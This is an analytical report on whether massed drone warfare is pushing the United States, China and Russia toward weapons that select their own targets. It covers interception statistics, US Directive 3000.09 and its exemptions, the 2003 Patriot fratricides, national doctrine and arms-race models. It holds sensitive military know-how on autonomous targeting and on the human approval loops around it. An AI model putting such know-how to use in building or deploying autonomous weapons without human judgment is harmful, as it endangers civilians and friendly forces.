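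A year later the attacks were larger and faster. Russia launched 6,421 drones in night attacks in November 2026, and Ukraine brought down 82 percent of them, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026). The anonymous analyst behind this tally adds up the Ukrainian air force's daily reports. About 44 percent of the drones had jet engines, and the tally implies that Ukraine stopped 73 percent of these and 89 percent of the rest.

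Ukraine is getting better at stopping Russia's jet-powered drones. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Ukraine intercepted about 55 percent of them in September, according to Myronyshena (2026). In the week of 22 to 28 November, it stopped 77 percent of 1,126 jet-powered drones and 91 percent of the slower ones, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026).

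All these rates rely on Ukrainian military figures and count decoys as successes. The night-time tally also leaves out many drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 Shahed-type drones and decoys brought down that month, over 1,000 more than the tally's count of night launches.

People probably still make most decisions to fire. The ministry credits the interceptions to aircraft, missile units, mobile gun teams, drone operators and electronic warfare. In a separate headline, it says private air defence groups have destroyed over 60 targets with automated turrets, equal to less than 1 percent of October's total.

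Human crews can keep up partly because even a huge attack is spread over a night and a country. The largest Russian night attack in November used 707 drones, about one a minute over 12 hours. Russia says it shot down 1,441 Ukrainian drones on the night of 16 to 17 November, about two a minute over the same length of time. The daily average it claims rose from 118 at the start of 2026 to 537 in November, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). Neither side says how many Ukrainian drones got through, so Russia's interception rate can't be calculated. Crews run short of time when many drones reach one place together, and national totals don't show how often that happens.

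Ukraine's worst results are against ballistic missiles, more because it lacks interceptors than because decisions are slow. From September to November 2026 it intercepted only 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or 8 percent, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Zelenskyy said Ukraine was receiving just 12 Patriot missiles a month. At that rate, software that fired faster would only have used up the supply sooner.

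### American forces against Iranian drones

Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the 2026 war, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. At its peak, Iran probably matched Russia's heaviest days, with about 700 launches. Some Gulf states reported stopping 80 to 90 percent. JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank, puts the interception rate for American, Israeli and Arab defences at over 90 percent. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, later said the United States and its partners had intercepted more than 6,000 one-way attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post.

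The drones that got through still killed American troops and damaged bases. Fortune (2026) reported that one US official called the response to the Shaheds "disappointing" because Iran was using a much more basic version than Russia launches at Ukraine.

Much of this defence relied on pilots. CSIS says the Gulf states generally kept their Patriots for missiles and used helicopters, aeroplanes and short-range ground weapons against drones. American fighter pilots shot down Shaheds with missiles costing about a million dollars each. Attacking the launch sites also gave the defenders more time. Iran's launches fell sharply after the fourth day as American and Israeli aircraft bombed its stocks, factories and launchers.

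Cooper told Congress in May that Iran had stopped using $35,000 drones, according to Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026*. If Iran's newer drones cost more, the cost exchange improves for the defenders, but the drones may also be harder to stop.

### Faster paperwork and automatic fire

The Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors within about eight days of the war's start. At $15,000 each, they cost about as much in total as 49 Patriot missiles. Driscoll did not say how many Shaheds the interceptors had shot down. Counter-drone equipment made up most of the Pentagon's 2026 deliveries to Central Command.

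On 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. The order is meant to speed up buying and fielding, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Vincent mentions no change in who approves a shot. The order therefore deals with the weeks or months before a weapon reaches a base, not the 15 seconds an operator spends checking a target. Lawyers still have to review the weapons, but an official who has to report every refusal has a reason to approve a system whose software needs more testing, so the order may still affect automation indirectly.

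US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before the military develops or fields it. It exempts weapons that defend a base or vehicle against sudden or saturation attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. A commander could therefore let a suitable system fire at incoming drones automatically under an operator's supervision.

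How often American units do this is not public. Merops uses AI to identify drones and close in on them, and it can fly autonomously or with a remote pilot. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether an operator has to confirm each target.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Patriot air defence batteries killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Two of them, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died on 23 March when an American battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down their British Tornado as it returned to base. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery had no link to the wider air defence network. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the software's classification and fired.

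On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system's software had wrongly indicated a ballistic missile. The crew readied the launchers while the system was in automatic mode, and it reportedly fired without a further order.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control.

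Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about one in 20,000, low enough for a realistic test programme to miss. Yet these errors killed three people in less than two weeks, because so many friendly aircraft were in the air. Automatic fire is most dangerous when the sky is full of friendly aircraft. In a drone war, this may coincide with a heavy attack, when automatic fire is most useful, because the defenders' own drones and interceptors share the sky with the attackers'.

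Human approval did not save the Tornado, because the crew that approved the shot had little to go on except the software's mistake. People can also make this kind of error without an automatic system. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members all survived. A Kuwaiti fighter pilot was probably responsible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A working identification signal and a network link might have protected the Tornado's crew better than an extra person approving the shot.

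### Shooting at missiles and shooting at people

Supporters of automatic defence can point to the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since about 1980. It can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. Few people object to it, because an anti-ship missile has nobody on board and software can recognise it from its speed and its course towards the ship. The gun also has a short range, and sailors can switch it off. These reasons do not apply to a drone that searches a town for soldiers, some of whom may be wounded, surrendering or hard to tell from civilians.

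A state can consistently let software shoot down drones and forbid it to attack people, and the American exemption makes that distinction. This is a good objection to the argument that mass attacks lead to autonomous killing. If mass attacks are the reason for automating, they justify automating only the defenses against incoming weapons.

However, the line is less secure for drones than for missiles. A Shahed flies about as fast as a light aircraft, so speed alone is not enough to identify it. An interceptor also needs a camera, a small computer and software that recognises a target and steers towards it, and a drone needs much the same parts to attack a truck. Armies that buy thousands of automated interceptors will therefore have much of the technology for automated attack, even if they never use it that way.

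Defenders also have a reason to widen what counts as defence. Mitchell notes that modern sensors can reveal where an attack was launched, which lets forces strike the source. Software that did this automatically would be firing at a launch crew in the name of defending a base. The American exemption would not cover a strike aimed at the crew, but a government could argue that the launcher was the target. The urgency used to justify automatic fire by the Phalanx is also missing, because hitting the launcher won't stop drones already in the air, so a person would usually have time to check first.

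### How attackers respond to better defences

Better defences might also push attackers to automate. The longest record of an attacker adapting to better defences is that of Russia's Geran drones, although people operated most of the defences they faced. Ukraine's interception rate for Gerans rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in May. Over the following year and a half, Russia fitted Gerans with satellite antennas that had more elements, up to 16, so that they could cancel jamming from more directions. Russia also used decoys and armed some Gerans with air-to-air missiles against helicopters and interceptors. It then added jet engines, as cheap interceptors became better at catching slow drones.

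Most of these changes required little or no automated target selection, and the radio links that Russia added gave operators more control. The clearest effect of the changes is to strengthen the case for automatic defence. Jet-powered drones leave defenders less time and require faster interceptors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*.

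Automated defences could still change this. A drone that has to dodge an interceptor cannot wait two or three seconds for a remote pilot's command, so software would have to do the dodging. This would automate the drone's flight, but a person could still have chosen the target.

Heavy losses are a more plausible reason to automate target selection. Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones at 20 targets, five at each, and the defenders stop 80 percent at random. The chance that all five drones sent at a given target fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. On average, six or seven of the 20 targets escape while others take two or more hits. If the 20 or so surviving drones could divide the targets among themselves in the last minute, they could hit nearly all of them. A person would struggle to reassign the drones that quickly, so the attacker would have a reason to let software do it. The software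 would decide which drone hit which target, but only from a list that a person had approved before launch.

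## How each military plans to use its drones

Software can divide targets among surviving drones only if a commander lets it. The third premise of the argument for automation is that commanders will go further and let software choose targets no person has approved. Doctrine is a good place to look for signs of this, because in it a military states what its weapons are for and how people are to command them. Doctrine for massed drones should also state what software may decide.

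The evidence for how each military plans to use its drones comes from written rules, officials' statements and what troops do, and these often conflict. A rule can permit a weapon that no unit uses, an official can promise more human control than the rules require, and soldiers at war can ignore both the rules and the promises. The United States publishes far more rules than the other two states. Russia publishes little, but its army uses drones in combat every day. China has neither published detailed rules nor fought a war with its drones, so the evidence on China is mostly speeches, newspaper articles and televised tests.

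### The United States: drones as ammunition

In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum titled *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. He told the armed services to treat small drones as consumables, like ammunition, instead of durable property, and he let colonels and Navy captains buy and test drones themselves. Every squad was to have cheap, expendable drones in 2026, beginning with units in the Indo-Pacific. His reasons were that drones were causing most of that year's casualties in Ukraine and that America's adversaries were together making millions of them a year.

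These plans call for large numbers of drones, but they rely on existing soldiers to fly them. An infantry squad has about nine people. If one of them flies the drone, the army doesn't need to recruit a pilot, but the squad has one fewer rifle in use while the drone is in the air. The memorandum covered buying and training, and it did not change the rules on target selection.

The best-known American plan for massed drones concerns Taiwan. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the new commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Thousands of drones in the air, on the water and under it would delay the invasion fleet for about a month while other American forces arrived. Most American ships and aircraft would have to travel much farther than China's, so the United States needs large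 numbers of cheap drones already in place.

That plan requires onboard software mainly because of the distance the drones must fly. Shahed-type drones launched at a group of landing ships 130 km away would take about 43 minutes to arrive. By then, ships moving at 20 knots could be anywhere within 27 km of their last detected position, an area of more than 2,000 square kilometres. If jamming blocks updates on the ships' position, the drones' software has to search for them, however many drones there are.

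American rules leave room for such an attack. Under Directive 3000.09, a particular flotilla can be a specific target group, just like a column of vehicles. If an operator picks the flotilla, software can pick the individual ships and the drones still count as semi-autonomous. The rules are less clear if the flotilla scatters. Tan raises the same problem with a swarm sent to attack a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have since split up to find cover, it is uncertain whether the swarm may seek out and attack them one by one. Attacks at sea pose a further difficulty because the Chinese military has practised carrying troops on civilian ferries.

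### From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

After Replicator's disappointing deliveries, the Pentagon passed the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). On 30 September he announced a new command, the fourth such organisation in little more than three years.

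In the American military, the services recruit, train and buy equipment, while the combatant commands direct forces in war. Autonomous Warfare Command would be the twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command would also have "service-like authorities", so it could do some of the buying itself. Special Operations Command already combines the two roles. Each service will also set up its own component of the new command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

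The Autonomous Warfare Command is so far only a planning team, Project Agincourt, led by Owen West, who previously ran the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo they sent out on 30 November. The Pentagon is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but West and Strasiser write that if Congress does not pass it, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

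Hegseth presented the command mainly as a way to speed up purchasing. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) also describes an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology. In the speech, Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need to adapt quickly, and he promised to link soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs more closely. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems "while winning the cost exchange". Its founding documents deal more with factories and budgets than with target selection, and Vincent mentions nothing in the memo about what software may attack.

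The Pentagon's plans also cover personnel. Hegseth announced new military occupations and career paths for what he called "autonomous warfighters", and the November memo set a 4 December deadline for the planners to direct the services on career fields in robotics. A military that expected to do without drone crews soon would have less reason to build careers for them. Some of these specialists may supervise swarms instead of flying single drones, so the plans are compatible with automated flight. But they suggest that the Pentagon does not see software as the only solution to a labour shortage.

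It is less clear who would command the drones in a war over Taiwan. The new command might lead drone units itself or, more likely given its mission, prepare and supply them for Indo-Pacific Command to use. This matters because, when a drone chooses its own target, the officer who sets the search area and target list makes most of the remaining human decisions.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

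The central rule of Directive 3000.09 is that designers must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that people can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. The American government deliberately leaves "appropriate" flexible. A crew could therefore comply when launching a drone that can select and attack targets without further human input.

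The directive works mainly by requiring reviews. Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches a 5 km by 5 km area of countryside for enemy artillery and attacks what it finds. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check that the drone will keep to the area and time its operator sets, that the design takes account of risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The Army then has to test the drone in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it.

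Officials must approve the drone a second time before units receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They look for test evidence that operators have the training to understand the drone's limits, that the controls are clear, and that engineers can reprogram the software fast enough to correct bad behaviour. A drone that cannot complete its attack within the set limits must break off or ask its operator for instructions. If jamming has cut the link, it must break off.

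Officials approve a design, however many drones are built from it, so a larger fleet creates no extra reviews. But they must review a weapon again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from the version they approved. Drone makers in Ukraine update their software within days when the enemy's jamming changes. Military operators flew 23 models in the Pentagon's September drone contest. If each had autonomous targeting and one substantial update a month, the same few officials would face 276 reviews a year. Most updates would probably be too small to require a review, but the example suggests that pressure to loosen the rules will come more from the pace of change than from the size of the fleet.

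The directive also exempts some weapons from senior review. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against saturation attacks. Another lets a weapon select and attack objects, but not people, to protect drones already on a mission, as long as an operator supervises it. The Pentagon could therefore send a swarm with armed escorts that shoot down interceptors automatically, and the escorts would not need senior review. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary can also waive the review for other weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must now tell Congress about every such waiver and report each year, until 2029, on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

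### The revision due in September

President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026, in one paragraph of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers artificial intelligence across the military and the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and must review it every year after that.

No revised text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to American rules. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without publishing it. The law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain its reasons, but does not require it to tell the public. If the Pentagon met the deadline, the committees should have known by early October.

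The memorandum could be used to argue for either loosening or tightening the directive. Trump wants the government to "accelerate" its use of AI and remove unnecessary barriers, which suggests shorter reviews. But the memorandum also calls for reliable and controllable systems, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. On a strict reading, a drone with no radio would not meet that definition once it was in the air. Commanders also remain accountable for how their forces use AI.

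NSPM-11 criticizes bureaucracy under earlier administrations and says that competitors are deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It also says that no company should be able to switch off or alter an AI system that troops depend on. It does not mention drones or a shortage of people to fly them, and its concerns do not depend on the size of the US drone fleet.

The Pentagon did revise its doctrine on choosing targets. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Western news report, is the account closest to the text. People initiate action under current rules, but the new doctrine reportedly describes a possible move to systems in which AI does so under human control. It also reportedly says that the speed of future wars and opponents' success with AI may require fully autonomous systems. A Joint Chiefs of Staff spokesperson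 said the changes followed years of study.

The Russian state owns Sputnik and has an interest in making American policy look reckless, and the wording has been translated at least once. But if the summary is accurate, it is the clearest sign from any of the three countries that military planners expect to hand target selection to machines one day. The stated reasons are speed and competition. Larger numbers of weapons can increase the need for speed, since weapons that arrive together leave less time for each decision, but a single fast missile creates the same problem.

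### What American officials say and what units do

In the summer of 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the military has never used autonomous capabilities without a human in the loop. The official cited Directive 3000.09, but the directive does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose their own targets. The official may have meant that people have been involved every time so far, a practice the Pentagon could change without changing the directive.

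Other official actions suggest that the Pentagon wants to remain free to use fully autonomous weapons. Earlier in 2026 it began requiring suppliers of AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. The Pentagon would have had less reason to fight over the limit on autonomous weapons if it had ruled them out, although officials might object to any company setting limits on the armed forces. The dispute also doesn't show that the Pentagon has such a weapon ready.

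The War Department's AI strategy, which Hegseth announced in January 2026, includes AI-powered swarms and "battle management agents" among seven priority projects. Both would let software coordinate more of an attack. The strategy is firm evidence that the department plans to automate coordination, but only weak evidence that it plans to let software select targets, since a swarm can work from a list of targets that a person has approved.

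American crews seem to use some drones with less autonomy than the software allows. Tan cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and hunt in groups. The company says the operator is "on the loop", which usually means supervising the weapon and stepping in if needed, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Tan found no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, though the Pentagon has not denied deploying one.

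A change of procedure could make a weapon like this autonomous without new hardware. To guard against this, the directive requires officials to review any weapon that has an autonomous mode, even if it also has a semi-autonomous one, and bars commanders from modifying an approved weapon to get around the review. The remaining barrier is official approval, which is a real obstacle in peacetime but a much smaller one in a war that is going badly.

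The war with Iran showed another way software can influence targeting. NOTUS notes that Anthropic's Claude model reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. A single officer approving them all would have had 86 seconds for each, while a team of twenty could have spent almost half an hour on each. The number of people who did the work is not public. Their workload came from the number of targets and would have been the same with crewed bombers. Early in the war, American forces also struck a girls' school that an apparently outdated record listed as a military site. Software can make a mistake like that, and the person who gives final approval can easily miss it.

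Senators from both parties want firmer rules. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgment, and it would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law. NOTUS points out that the bill does not define "appropriate judgment", so it would make the existing standard harder to abolish but not much clearer.

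### China: intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers divide modern war into three stages. Mechanised warfare depended on engines and armour, and "informatised" warfare on sensors and networks. The next stage is "intelligentised" warfare, in which militaries use artificial intelligence for everything from supply and planning to command and weapons control. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". In his report to the Communist Party congress in 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces, and in July 2026 he issued an instruction on such forces.

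This doctrine was official policy three years before FPV drones came into mass use in Ukraine, which suggests that it did not originate from fleet size. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, traced much of the early interest to 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat a champion at Go. Chinese officers took the match as a sign that software might outthink human commanders. Drones later became a natural place to apply the theory.

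Purchasing records show that the Chinese military wants AI for many purposes. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI-related contracts that the military awarded in 2020. Intelligent and autonomous vehicles formed the largest group. Others covered reconnaissance, electronic warfare, training simulations, and software that predicts when equipment will need repair. These contracts are better evidence than speeches because they show what the military paid for. But the public records leave out secret purchases, which probably include the most advanced weapons, and a contract for an autonomous vehicle seldom reveals whether the vehicle is meant to choose targets.

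China would probably use massed drones mainly against Taiwan. Old J-6 fighters converted into drones could draw fire and use up Taiwan's air defence missiles, while smaller drones look for launchers, radars and command posts that survive the first strikes. Russia also tries to overwhelm air defences with drones in Ukraine, but China's drones would have the added problem of reaching an island.

Atlas, the truck-launched swarm from the state company CETC, suits a military that wants to attack many targets and has to carry every crew across the sea. One vehicle can direct up to 96 drones, which reduces the number of crews needed. It also keeps control in few hands, because a senior officer can supervise one vehicle more easily than 96 pilots. CETC advertises drones that need no human control, but its advertising is not evidence of what commanders are allowed to do. China has no public rulebook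 like the US Directive 3000.09, which specifies the officials who must approve a weapon that selects its own targets.

### Fast drones and party control

A Chinese commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, and a Communist Party committee within the unit oversees major decisions. This arrangement keeps the army loyal to the party but can slow decisions. Since 30 July 2026, the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, has published at least four articles urging more freedom for front-line commanders, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), which draws on reporting by the South China Morning Post.

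The July article recommended mission command, a Western practice in which a superior sets the objective and the subordinate decides how to reach it. In October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that armies in recent wars had missed opportunities because troops needed approval "level by level" before they could strike. They proposed that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards. They also argued that large headquarters are easy to find and destroy, and that a unit that already has the authority to act can keep fighting if its headquarters is destroyed.

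On 2 November, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute took Ukraine's Delta software as their model. They argued that time has become scarcer than firepower, and wrote that Ukrainian units can hit a target inside their assigned area without asking for permission again if a superior has authorized them beforehand.

A hypothetical case shows why slow approval is a concern. A company of Chinese soldiers finds a missile launcher that will drive away in 12 minutes, and its drone needs 6 minutes to get there. If three levels of command must approve the strike and each takes 3 minutes, the drone arrives after 15 minutes, when the launcher has gone. If the company commander already has the authority to strike, the drone arrives with almost 6 minutes to spare. Software that chose the target would save only the few seconds the commander spends looking at the screen. Nearly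 all the delay comes from the chain of command, so China could remove it by trusting company commanders to approve strikes.

American analysts cited by DroneXL doubt that the party will delegate command, and Shi and Zhao wrote that delegation has limits and that major operations should stay under central command. The articles are commentaries, not orders, and the one on Delta appeared on a page about foreign armies. They do show that Chinese officers are allowed to discuss the problem in public, which usually requires some approval from above.

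A party that distrusts its officers could turn to software instead. For years, Chinese military media have criticised commanders for the "five incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation or make operational decisions. A drone follows a target list from headquarters exactly and needs no commissar to supervise it. On this view, central control would make automation more attractive almost regardless of the number of drones. But software would also take the decision away from the party committee at the moment of attack, when a mistake such as sinking a neutral ship could widen the war. As reported, PLA Daily asked for people to have more authority and did not ask for software to approve strikes, which is modest evidence against the premise that militaries will turn to software.

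### Russia: Rubicon and the Unmanned Systems Forces

At the start of the war, Russia's drone projects were scattered among army units, volunteers and companies. In August 2024 its defence minister, Andrei Belousov, set up the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies to bring much of this work together. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), the centre combines research, purchasing, training and combat, and covers air, ground and sea drones. Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to combine purchasing and combat in a similar way three years later.

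Rubicon's combat units include crews flying FPV and fixed-wing attack drones, crews flying reconnaissance drones to find targets for them, and squads that jam or bring down Ukrainian drones. The units became known in early 2025 for attacking the supply road to Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region, and have since spent much of their effort hunting Ukrainian drone crews. Russia uses massed drones in two main ways. Near the front, they cut off and wear down enemy troops. Further away, Gerans and decoys overload air defences and strike power stations, factories and cities.

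The Rubicon centre grew from 1,450 people in 2025 to about 5,000 in 2026. Russia says that deliveries of drones to its troops more than doubled over roughly the same period, so Rubicon's staff grew faster than the country's supply of drones. If a force were replacing operators with software, its drone supply would grow faster than its staff. Some of Rubicon's new staff probably came from other units, and the centre is only a small part of the army. Its growth has also caused problems that could make automation more attractive later. The institute reports that recruits are now of lower quality and that support for the front-line units is under strain.

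Russia also has a larger organisation, the Unmanned Systems Forces, which is a separate branch of the military. Belousov announced plans for it in December 2024, and one of its commanders said in November 2025 that it had been formed. Ukraine had created a branch with the same name in 2024, so Russia was at least partly imitating Ukraine. Ukrainian commanders expect the Russian branch to grow to well over 100,000 people. Even if that estimate is too high, Russia is clearly adding crews as it adds drones.

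Russia has published no rules on autonomous weapons as detailed as the American directive, so analysts have to infer from wreckage and combat reports which decisions it leaves to software. Russia gave operators more control over its Gerans and lets pilots choose the targets of most Molniyas, but it probably left the choice to software in some V2Us and in the Molniyas it sent to Zaporizhzhia. A single doctrine on human control would probably not produce this mixture. Russian engineers seem to give each drone whatever gets it past Ukrainian jamming and defences, and commanders seem to accept the result.

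Russia's defence ministry has also released combat video for training AI. People mark the tanks, trucks or soldiers in thousands of frames, and a program learns to recognise similar shapes in new ones. The program can then help steer a drone in its final approach to a target, or select the target itself. Releasing the video is therefore a clear sign that Russia wants better recognition software, but it doesn't show whether a person or the software will decide what to attack.

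Apart from any shortage of pilots, large drone fleets may encourage automation because their flights produce video that could help train software to replace pilots. Every FPV flight records real targets in real weather and under real camouflage. If Russia launches 8,200 drones a day and only one in ten returns a usable minute of video, its programmers gain almost 14 hours of footage daily. The United States and China have no equal source because they are not fighting a war of this kind.

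### Which plans follow from numbers

| State | Plan or practice | Kind of evidence | Main reason | Does it follow from numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Treating small drones as ammunition | Written order | Cheap drones used in bulk | Yes |
| United States | Filling the Taiwan Strait with drones | Official statement | Too few other forces nearby at the start | Yes |
| United States | Autonomous Warfare Command | Speech and memo | Slow purchasing and the cost exchange | Partly |
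| United States | AI that may one day initiate attacks | Written doctrine, known second-hand | Speed and rivals' progress | Mostly not |
| China | Intelligentized warfare | Official papers and speeches | A theory of how technology changes war | No |
| China | One vehicle directing 96 drones | Televised test | Many drones, few operators | Yes |
| China | Strikes without approval from above | Newspaper commentaries | Slow command and vulnerable headquarters | No |
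| Russia | Rubicon and the Unmanned Systems Forces | Observed practice and official statements | Scattered projects and a growing supply of drones | Partly |
| Russia | Onboard target selection | Observed practice | Jamming | No |

The number of drones affects how militaries buy them, organise units and coordinate attacks more than it affects whether software may choose a target. That possibility appears in American targeting doctrine and in Russia's V2U drone because of speed, competition and jamming. All three states are also trying other remedies, which arguments that large fleets require automation often leave out. The United States is creating drone careers, Russia is expanding its drone units, and Chinese officers are asking for permission to act without waiting.

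A defender of the argument could answer that doctrine always lags behind events. None of these militaries has yet launched 10,000 drones in an hour, and one that did might find within a day that its approval rules were unworkable.

The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. If they mean it, the American decision to develop them depends less on how many drones the Pentagon owns than on what it believes China and Russia are building.

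## Whether the three states are in an arms race

The fourth premise of the argument for automation is that each state's automation leads the others to automate. Officials often talk as if this were obvious. In August 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, warned that China could overtake the United States in technology and endanger its economic and military superiority, according to RIA Novosti's *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026). But an official who wants a bigger budget has a reason to describe a rival as close behind. Evidence that one state's programmes change when another's do would be stronger than such warnings.

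### Arms races and what resembles them

An arms race is a fast military build-up by rivals, each driven at least partly by what the others do. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a stricter definition, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) applied to military AI. Under this definition, military spending must grow abnormally fast in at least two states at once, because of their rivalry rather than pressures at home. The states must also be roughly equal in strength and pay close attention to each other in their defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent and as high as 25. A standard example of an arms race is the competition between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War.

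In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, even if it has no plans to attack them. The American idea of filling the Taiwan Strait with drones to stop an invasion fleet could have this effect. A drone that can reach a landing ship can often reach a port too, so Chinese planners might respond by buying more air defences and drones. A security dilemma can lead to an arms race, but it can also continue for decades with modest spending on both sides.

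Some build-ups have little to do with a rival's arms. As part of ordinary modernisation, the US Air Force wants a cheaper replacement for the Reaper, and it would probably want one even if China stopped building drones. Militaries also copy weapons that work. The American LUCAS is modelled on Iran's Shahed, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). Companies copy as well. The Chinese firm Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations that the US military had helped to fund, according to Martina's *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (2026).

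In an arms race, one side would slow its building if the other stopped, whereas a side that was only modernising or copying would continue. Analysts cannot test this on China or the United States, so they have to compare the dates of decisions and the reasons officials gave for them.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, described arms races with a pair of equations. For one of two rival states:

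yearly change in own arms = k × rival's arms − a × own arms + g

The rival's equation is the same with the roles swapped. In each equation, k measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms, and a measures how much the burden of its own arms holds it back. The constant push, g, covers everything that does not depend on the rival's arms, such as an old grievance or an ambitious arms industry.

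Suppose two identical states have 100 units of arms each, with k = 0.1, a = 0.2 and g = 10. Each year, the response to the rival's arms adds 10 units to a state's total, the burden removes 20 and the constant push adds 10, so the total doesn't change. If a third identical state joins and each reacts to both others, the response to rivals doubles and cancels the burden. The constant push then adds 10 units to each state's total every year without end.

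The table shows the arms each state holds if all start from zero and adjust once a year.

| Years | No reaction to rivals (k = 0) | Two states | Three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| 3 | 24 | 27 | 30 |
| 10 | 45 | 65 | 100 |
| 20 | 49 | 88 | 200 |
| Eventually | 50 | 100 | No limit |

Three rival states can therefore keep building up their arms without limit even if any two of them alone would have reached a stable level. In general, a group of n identical states reaches a stable level only if (n − 1) × k is less than a.

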